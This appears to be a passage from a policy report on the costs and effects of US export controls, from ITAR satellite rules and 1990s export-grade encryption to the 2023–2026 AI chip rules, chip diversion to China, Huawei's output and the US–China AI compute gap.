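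A rough calculation suggests how much of American companies' lost satellite revenue was due to the controls. World revenue from making satellites averaged about $10 billion a year from 2002 to 2006. With their old share of 63 per cent, American companies would have earned $6.3 billion a year instead of $4.2 billion. The $588 million a year in lost sales that companies blamed on licensing would explain a little over a quarter of the gap, even if all of it had been satellite sales. The true share could be higher, because the $588 million leaves out contracts that companies never tried to win, or lower, because companies that wanted looser controls had a reason to blame licensing.

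European competitors began to advertise products as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts that needed State Department approval. Over a third of the American companies surveyed said such products had affected them. Some also claimed that the European Space Agency had told European firms to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid to develop substitutes.

A satellite without American parts could also use a Chinese rocket. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes one such satellite, made for the European operator Eutelsat, that China was due to launch in 2010. China's launch price was reportedly up to 40 per cent below its Western competitors'. A small American parts maker could therefore lose a European customer because of a rule aimed at China, even if the State Department would have approved the sale. The customer partly wanted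 the cheaper launch, so the effects of the controls and price competition can't be fully separated.

A 2008 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that the controls had especially hurt second- and third-tier suppliers, because export sales helped pay for their research and development. The study used a survey of more than 200 American companies, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008). This was probably the BIS survey, in which case the two reports don't provide independent evidence. The group behind the study also had close ties to industry, and its co-chairs included a former Lockheed Martin executive, according to CSIS's *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*. The Space Foundation (2019) describes a separate 2007 survey in which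 smaller companies were again more likely to report harm.

All of this evidence is what companies reported about themselves. The difference between large and small firms is still fairly convincing, because both had the same reason to complain. The United States also kept most commercial communications satellites under these controls until 2014, when it returned them to Commerce Department rules.

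### Weak encryption that came home

Export controls can also make a product less safe. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export web browsers and servers only with weak encryption, typically 40-bit keys to scramble messages and 512-bit keys to set up a connection. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and the 128-bit keys in the domestic versions had 2^88 times as many. Software makers built a weak "export-grade" mode into American servers so that the servers could communicate with foreign browsers.

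The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but much software kept the old modes. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could ask the server for an export-grade key, which flawed browsers accepted even though they hadn't requested one. The attacker could then break the 512-bit key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the US National Security Agency's public website.

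Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described a similar attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Many servers used the same 512-bit numbers to set up export-grade connections. After a week of preparatory calculation on the most common set, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that this would expose connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular websites.

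Programmers share the blame, because they left old code in place for 15 years and some browsers had bugs. But without the export rule there would have been no export-grade mode to exploit. The chip controls don't carry the same risk, since they limit the performance of the chips foreigners can buy, not their security. The encryption case would be more relevant to a rule that led an AI developer to maintain a less secure version of its model for foreign customers.

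### American suppliers of blacklisted firms

The strongest statistical evidence on modern controls concerns American companies with Chinese customers. BIS keeps lists of foreign firms that American companies may supply only with a licence or after extra checks. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) compared American suppliers that had a Chinese customer added to a list with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after.

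Suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict, mostly within a few days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the 156 suppliers in the sample lost about $130 billion in total. Compared with similar firms, the suppliers' revenue then fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Spending on buildings and equipment didn't clearly change, which suggests that most firms still expected to need their factories.

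After a customer was listed, banks also provided less in term loans to its suppliers, charged them higher interest and shortened their loans. The researchers found this in confidential Federal Reserve records of loans from 38 banks to 331 exporters, 71 of which had listed customers. A supplier could therefore lose a customer and find it harder to borrow while it looked for a new one.

Most suppliers didn't find replacement customers. Over the next three years, they gained no significant number of new customers in the United States, the European Union or friendly Asian countries.

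Suppliers also stopped selling to some Chinese companies that weren't on the lists. The rate at which they ended such relationships rose by 50 to 75 per cent, and they began at least 60 per cent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further controls or the resale of goods to listed companies. This is the best evidence of over-compliance with an export control, though some of the refusals may have been sensible. Fixed checking costs would give suppliers a reason to drop small customers sooner, but the study doesn't show whether they did.

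The study's business results exclude 17 of 156 cases because the first listing of a customer hadn't caused the supplier's largest fall in share price. That could make the average effect look bigger, although the study reports similar but noisier results with those cases included. A fall in share price also measures what investors expect, not money already lost. The affected suppliers were all publicly traded and tended to be larger than other exporters, so the results don't show how a private start-up would cope. Most of the listings also came before the chip rules.

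Critics of the study mostly dispute its importance rather than its figures. In a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the researchers, CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that controls reduce American companies' profits, but argues that a company's position relative to foreign competitors matters more and that the greater danger is letting those competitors supply China instead. A footnote in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites another CSIS analysis, which found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. Both findings could be right, because a company can lose sales and still protect its research budget for several years.

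No comparable study of buyers in third countries seems to exist. Such a study would need to track their orders, prices and delivery dates, which private companies rarely publish.

### What a licence delay costs

The public figures on licensing are too broad to show how long a chip buyer will wait. Reuters reported in August 2025 that, across all products, BIS had taken an average of 38 days per application in fiscal year 2023 and denied about 2 per cent of some 38,000. By the time of the report, BIS had a backlog that one official called the longest in more than 30 years. Under a 1995 presidential order, agencies should settle an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, but applicants often wait longer.

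HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures a House of Representatives committee released in November 2026. So a licence requirement doesn't necessarily stop large sales, even to the main target. But the figure doesn't show how long applicants waited or how a small buyer's application would fare.

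One way to put a price on a delay is to ask what it would cost to rent the same chips in the meantime. Take the Brazilian university that ordered 64 H100s. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip-hour, a wait of 38 days would cost

64 × 24 × 38 × $3 ≈ $175,000

If the chips cost $30,000 each, this adds about 9 per cent to the price. A wait of 106 days, the average that satellite companies faced in 2006, would add about 25 per cent. The university could save the money, but only by postponing its research.

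### Who hosts and controls AI chips

Countries differ enormously in how much computing power they could lose. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, of the University of Oxford, found that large public cloud companies offer AI chips in only about 30 countries. According to *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), this work divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" with chips suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI computing.

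A survey of public clouds misses companies that buy chips for themselves or rent them out privately. National totals are also patchy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset includes only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing performance. The broad division between countries with many chips and countries with none is probably right, but precise rankings are unreliable.

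A country that hosts chips may not control them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. It suggests that the US government's legal reach over these operators may be its strongest influence on AI abroad after export controls. The November 2026 rule exempts American companies, which could increase their share in the five countries the rule names. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the likely result as a two-tier market for cloud providers.

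### How governments responded

Governments objected to the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration published it in January 2025. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about US limits on some EU countries' access to chips, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, which the rule placed in its middle tier, also protested. The governments evidently expected losses, but the rule's chip caps never took effect, so these statements don't measure an actual loss.

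The response to the November 2026 rule has been more cooperative, at least in public. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He expected some effect on goods shipped through Singapore but thought the country could manage it. He was more worried about chips for local companies and data centres. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported chip revenue, but only about 1 per cent of the chips are used there because most go straight to other countries. The sales figures therefore greatly overstate how much computing power Singapore could lose.

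Malaysia has promised to comply and is negotiating with the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the country's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the effects and said Western companies dominated large-scale cloud computing there. If so, the American exemption protects much of Malaysia's industry, and the burden falls mainly on local and other foreign operators. No comparable official response from Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil seems to have been widely reported by the start of December.

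Malaysia has also been adding its own rules. Since July 2025, it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that, days before the American rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI. The government has also pledged to tell operators not to host or serve companies that the United States has blacklisted.

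The disclosure duty may make BIS more likely to approve Malaysian applications. But it could burden a small data centre with no Chinese customers, which would have to report to its own government while its supplier applied to the American one. The size of that burden will depend on details left open in the minister's reported statement, such as whether small sites are exempt and how often they must report.

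### What is known about losses so far

Share prices are the only hard numbers so far. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced the new rule, the Malaysian companies MN Holdings and Critical Holdings each lost nearly 20 per cent of their market value, and YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, lost almost 10 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. But investors were guessing about future business, and they had also just learned of a smuggling scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

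Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, said that developers had put data-centre deals in Malaysia on hold. They did so before the rule appeared, so fear of new controls may have caused the delays, or the projects may have had other problems. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, he also forecast "delays of months" for new projects with Chinese links.

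CIMB, a Malaysian bank, forecast that in the worst case the chip restrictions would reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.81. This assumes that the rule disrupts data centres for six months and postpones a quarter of the capacity under construction. The national effect would be small even then, but a local operator that couldn't get enough chips to fill its data centre could go out of business. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, but this was before the rule existed, so the figure doesn't show how investors have reacted to it.

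No public data yet compare chip prices or delivery times in the five countries before and after the rule. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says shipments already in transit on 19 November can proceed under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December. Any delays to the first orders that need licences may therefore not appear until 2027.

### Capital, electricity and skills

Many poorer countries have few AI chips for reasons largely unrelated to export controls. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that weak electricity grids, water shortages and poor internet connections are barriers to AI regardless of a region's software skills. It does not test this argument against the effect of licences, but comparing countries offers a crude test.

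Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana host very little AI computing, even though BIS did not add them to its chip controls in 2023 or 2026. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have been under licence requirements since 2023, yet they are building some of the largest data centres planned anywhere. Malaysia grew into a regional hub while it could buy chips without a destination-based licence. Licences therefore can't explain why Kenya has so few chips. Money is a much better explanation, though the Gulf states also had the political influence to negotiate better terms.

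Borrowing costs alone can outweigh a moderate delay. Suppose a company borrows $40 million to buy 1,000 H100s with servers and networking, and repays the loan after four years. These figures are illustrative.

- At 6 per cent interest it pays $2.4 million a year, and at 15 per cent it pays $6 million. Over four years, expensive credit costs an extra $14.4 million.
- A three-month wait for a licence costs $1.5 million in interest at the higher rate. If the company would have rented out 70 per cent of its capacity at $3 per chip-hour, it also loses about $4.6 million in income. The total is $6.1 million.

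The wait would cost as much as the expensive credit only if it lasted about seven months. Electricity prices matter less. The chips' 125 servers would draw up to 1.3 megawatts, so an increase from 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $1.1 million a year, excluding cooling. Frequent power cuts could cost much more because the chips would sit idle.

A shortage of skilled engineers would hurt a Kenyan company that rents chips abroad as much as one that owns them, and it would remain a problem even if BIS abolished every licence requirement.

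For the poorest countries, then, licences are rarely the first obstacle. They matter more in places such as Malaysia and Brazil, where companies can raise money and find electricity. A refusal is worse than any delay because money can't lawfully overcome it. Licences can also make capital harder to get. Hendrichs told CNA that when a company can't tell a lender when its chips will arrive, "the financing waits". Dechert advises lenders to consider how a late licence would affect a data centre's revenue and the value of its collateral. A large American cloud company can pay for chips out of its own profits, but a local operator that depends on a loan may have to borrow at a higher rate, or go without the loan, while BIS decides.

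## Have chip export controls slowed their targets?

Chip export controls have very probably left Chinese developers with much less computing power than they would otherwise have. How far this has set back their AI models is less certain, and nobody has measured how much of the effect comes from the rules on third countries.

### What the controls were for

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it wanted to limit the ability of countries under a US arms embargo to modernise their armed forces and violate human rights. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had stated a broader aim shortly before the first controls in 2022. He said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

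By January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider some sales to China, it described the goal as American technological superiority. It wanted to keep China's advanced computing from overtaking American capabilities or supply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

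The controls could keep Chinese companies far behind American ones and still fail to hold back China's military, because a military laboratory might need only a few thousand smuggled chips. Most public evidence is about the companies, since militaries don't publish details of their computing.

Even for companies, the effect is hard to see:

effect of the controls = (China's lag with controls) − (China's lag without them)

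Researchers can observe how far the best Chinese model lags behind the best American one, but not how far it would have lagged without the export controls. Suppose the lag is seven months. The controls have added five months if it would otherwise have been two, and nothing if it would have been seven anyway. So neither an impressive Chinese model nor an American model at the top of a ranking proves whether the controls worked.

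### Chips bought and chips diverted

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). Annual sales there still grew from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, because demand for AI chips rose everywhere. These figures include Hong Kong and cover all of Nvidia's products.

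Much of the legal trade was in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring licences for it in April 2025. Together, those chips had the computing speed of about 220,000 H100s.

Chinese buyers also obtained chips that the controls prohibited. The main public estimates of these diverted chips are below, in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

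| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree partly because they share data. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the Center for a New American Security's (CNAS) estimate for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method. CNAS (2025) drew partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, but CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

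Epoch used two methods to estimate how many controlled chips have been diverted to China. The first added up alleged cases of diversion, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimated how many dealers in China sell controlled chips and how many each sells, which gave a median of about 700,000.

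The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of chip diversion is detected. Epoch considered detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators had found 150,000 diverted chips, the total would be about 190,000 at a rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Diversion would explain the gap, but so could customs officials in the two countries classifying the same goods differently.

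Smuggling partly offset a tighter control in spring 2025. The Financial Times reported that dealers smuggled more than $1 billion of chips into China from April to July, while the United States was blocking the H20. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 imports had averaged about the same amount per quarter, if China received its 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s over five quarters. Some of the smuggling would have happened anyway, so not all of it replaced lost H20s. But the ban reduced China's supply by less than it reduced legal sales.

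### The Megaspeed case

One of the largest alleged diversions involves the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. According to reporting that Epoch cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s, because most were newer models. Epoch considers it possible that none of them reached China.

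According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the cloud company Megaspeed a month later. Commerce didn't add Megaspeed to its Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce listed six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time.

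Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that nobody has established that it did. Prosecutors have not charged the company. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A Chinese developer could therefore have used chips that stayed in Malaysia without any smuggling, and such rentals appeared to be legal until November 2026.

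### What Huawei can make

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, just under 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship. The Hudson Institute, which argues that the controls work, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

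Huawei's biggest problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Epoch breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

| Memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, available in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
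| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which limits how powerful each chip can be.

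This is the clearest evidence that the controls have slowed China, but it mostly concerns controls on memory and chipmaking machines. Those controls would limit Huawei even if universities in Brazil could import servers without a licence.

Rated speed also understates how useful Huawei's chips are for some purposes. Epoch assumes that Huawei's best 2026 chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, but both offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than computing speed when a finished model is generating text, so Huawei's chips substitute better for Nvidia's in running models than in training them. But Nvidia's software is more mature, and its customers usually get closer to the rated speed.

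### Computing power rented abroad

Rented computing power is the hardest part of China's supply to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts total sales of AI chips from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which a total of about 9 million are commercially available to rent. If Chinese companies rented only 5 per cent of this rental total, they would have another 450,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what Huawei will make in 2026.

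There are signs that Chinese companies rent a lot of computing capacity abroad. Leading Chinese AI laboratories had found access outside China to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity in foreign data centres days before the November rule appeared.

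The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 each, $44 billion would buy 1.1 million B300s, with far more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output. The forecast may also include lost sales to customers with no Chinese tenants, so it isn't an estimate of what China rents, but it suggests that renting could matter more than smuggling.

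### How far behind is China in computing power?

Epoch puts its median estimate of diverted chips at roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, implying a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its analysis of customs records suggests that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The United States therefore has about seven times as much as China.

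A gap like this can be expressed as a delay. If one country has k times as much computing power as another and both grow by a factor of g each year, the second country needs

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

to reach the first country's present level. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With k at 7.2 and g at 2.5, the delay is about 2.2 years.

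The controls didn't cause all of this. American companies have spent far more on data centres, and might have done so without the controls. A crude estimate of what China would have had otherwise is that its share of the world's AI computing power would equal its 26 per cent share of Nvidia's revenue in 2021. That would be 2.6 times its present share, and the shortfall would amount to a delay of about a year. This estimate assumes that Chinese companies would have matched the worldwide investment boom, which is doubtful. It also ignores the computing power they rent abroad, which makes their real shortfall smaller.

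H100-equivalents don't measure memory, software or the connections between chips. National totals also don't show how the chips are distributed, which matters because training one very large model requires many chips in one place, or several sites with fast connections between them. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the estimated capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

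### The gap between models

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about four to eight months behind closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so this gap is also a rough guide to how far behind they are.

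Epoch's estimate relies on an index that combines results from many tests of released models, so it misses models that American developers keep to themselves. It can also overstate the abilities of models trained to do well on popular tests. The Institute's comparison doesn't separate nationality from openness, because it leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones. Both estimates were made before Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners.

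Average scores on general tests may understate the gap in the abilities that worry American officials most, such as planning a long cyberattack. A model can do well on short questions but fail at a task that takes hundreds of steps. A comparison on cyber tasks would be more useful for judging the controls than a general ranking, provided the American models were tested without the safeguards that make them refuse such requests.

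A two-year delay in national computing power might produce only a seven-month delay in models because Chinese developers can concentrate their chips on a few projects, rent more abroad, learn from published research and train on the answers of American models. The chip shortage may have a clearer effect on the number of customers they can serve. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A lack of chips could explain part of this gap, but so could low prices and giving models away.

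### What Chinese companies say and what they pay

Some Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at most a 20 per cent chance that any Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American developers could devote a great deal to research.

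Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips, because Chinese companies could make up for weaker ones by connecting many together.

All of them had motives that could have biased their statements. A developer may complain of a chip shortage to excuse a weak model or to persuade Beijing to allow more imports. Huawei sells the main alternative to Nvidia's chips, and the People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper. Lin's remark is more credible than most because it was unflattering to his employer.

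Prices are better evidence than interviews. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is about $112,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Servers with newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

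The server prices come from one unnamed person. If they are accurate, Chinese companies can't easily replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones, or they wouldn't pay so much. But we can't tell from the prices which government caused the shortage, because by then Beijing was restricting imports as well.

### Delay or substitution?

Supporters of the controls argue that every year of delay is valuable, even if China eventually makes its own chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives them some support. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because Chinese software is unreliable and poorly documented. The performance gap between individual Western and Chinese chips is also growing, and Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip next year to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's.

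Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms intensified their work on AI chips after 2022, and that American officials came to believe that selling the H200 could slow China's push for independence. Chinese developers may also have learned to train good models with fewer chips because chips were scarce. If so, the controls gave the United States a few years' lead but strengthened its competitor in the long run.

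Neither China's shift to domestic chips nor its developers' efficient training methods can show on its own whether the controls have slowed China. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. DeepSeek publishes many of its training methods, and American developers with more chips can use them too, so an efficiency gain narrows the gap between the two countries only if the Americans can't copy it or get less out of it.

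Seeing what Chinese companies bought without interference from either government would be more informative. If they chose Huawei's chips for training at similar prices, substitution would have succeeded. The high prices for H200s suggest it hasn't. The case for a long delay would be much weaker if Huawei's output using only Chinese memory reached 10 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, rather than the 1 per cent Epoch considers possible.

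The evidence so far suggests that the controls are slowing their targets and will keep doing so until at least about 2028. The effect after that is much less certain. Huawei plans to get round SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made this way isn't due until 2030.

### The H200 experiment

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China and began deciding case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

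These licences require customer checks and laboratory tests. An exporter also has to show that sales to China won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments to China of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The chips also have to pass through the United States, which charges a 25 per cent tariff on them.

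BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur. In May, BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that Chinese companies abroad still needed licences (Quartz, 2026).

Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, and the first deliveries came in August. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each, but Beijing wouldn't approve large imports. James (2026) reported that month, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

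If the Hong Kong figure is right, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips earlier or not yet counted them as sales, or the sources may have exaggerated the number.

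On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused to accept them.

China's own limits on chip imports make the effect of American controls much harder to measure. Since 2025, Chinese developers have been short of Nvidia chips partly because their government restricted imports, first of the H20 and then of the H200. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it would be wrong to attribute the whole change to American controls. But Beijing may have restricted imports because it learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. In that case, some of the shortage is an indirect effect of American policy.

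The US also kept changing its rules. It blocked H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November (BIS, 2025). A developer might take a year to order chips, install them and train a model, so few of these policies lasted long enough to have a clear effect on the models.

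### What did the rules on third countries add?

Chip diversion grew after BIS extended its licence requirement to 43 countries in October 2023. CNAS judged it relatively small in late 2023, while Epoch's median estimate is 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and three times that for 2025. Even so, without the extension, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could have bought chips openly, and perhaps in much larger numbers. But part of the trade moved to countries that BIS had left out, such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies could also rent computing power.

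The November 2026 rule targets both routes. Its benefit depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent and how easily they can replace it, and nobody has published good figures for either. Suppose they have 2 million H100-equivalents at home and rent another 1 million abroad. If the rule ended all the renting, their total would fall from 3 million to 2 million. By the formula above, that would be a delay of

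ln(3 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.44 years

or about five months. If they replaced half of the lost computing with smuggled or domestic chips, the delay would be about two and a half months. These are delays in computing power, and the effect on models could be smaller. A few months may still be worth a lot to the US government, particularly if it uses them to prepare for dangerous capabilities.

Most of that benefit would come from the control on large data centres that serve Chinese companies. The licence requirement for every chip shipped to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries probably adds much less, especially for small orders. Epoch's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The accusations against Megaspeed and against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, account for 89 per cent of that total, while cases small enough for the Diffusion Rule's small-order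 exception (up to 1,699 H100-equivalents) account for less than 1 per cent.

An obvious weakness of this comparison is that investigators and journalists are more likely to notice big cases. Reporters in China have found many dealers who sell a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. Some of those chips may come from the large diversions, but others may not. A generous exemption would also encourage smugglers to split their orders among several companies. BIS could limit the damage by adding together all orders from buyers with the same owner and requiring a short report on each sale.

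Under such an exemption, the Brazilian university that wants 64 chips would have to file a report instead of waiting for a licence. BIS could also let local cloud companies earn the exemption that American ones receive automatically, if they passed the same ownership checks and allowed inspections. American companies can be a source of diversion too, as in the Supermicro case.

The data-centre control has a better justification, but it needs clearer limits. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires data centres already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies to get a licence, but doesn't define "significant". BIS could define it as 12 million TPP, explain whether it counts unrelated customers together, and let existing operators continue while it decides on their applications. None of these changes would make it easier for a Chinese company to rent a large cluster.

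The customer checks may be worth keeping even if they stop little renting at first. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs the kind of information they collect to enforce its existing policies and see how China gets round them. BIS could use it to publish how much computing power foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies, and could also publish how many licences it refuses and how long small buyers wait. Those figures would show within a year or two whether the rule was reducing China's supply or mostly delaying other buyers' orders.

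Faster enforcement might achieve more than either requirement. BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List under rules that long predated November 2026, but it did so only 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Listing a suspect burdens only that company and its suppliers, rather than every buyer without an American parent, as a countrywide licence requirement does.

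## Have frontier AI laws changed what developers do, and can they exempt small firms and still work?

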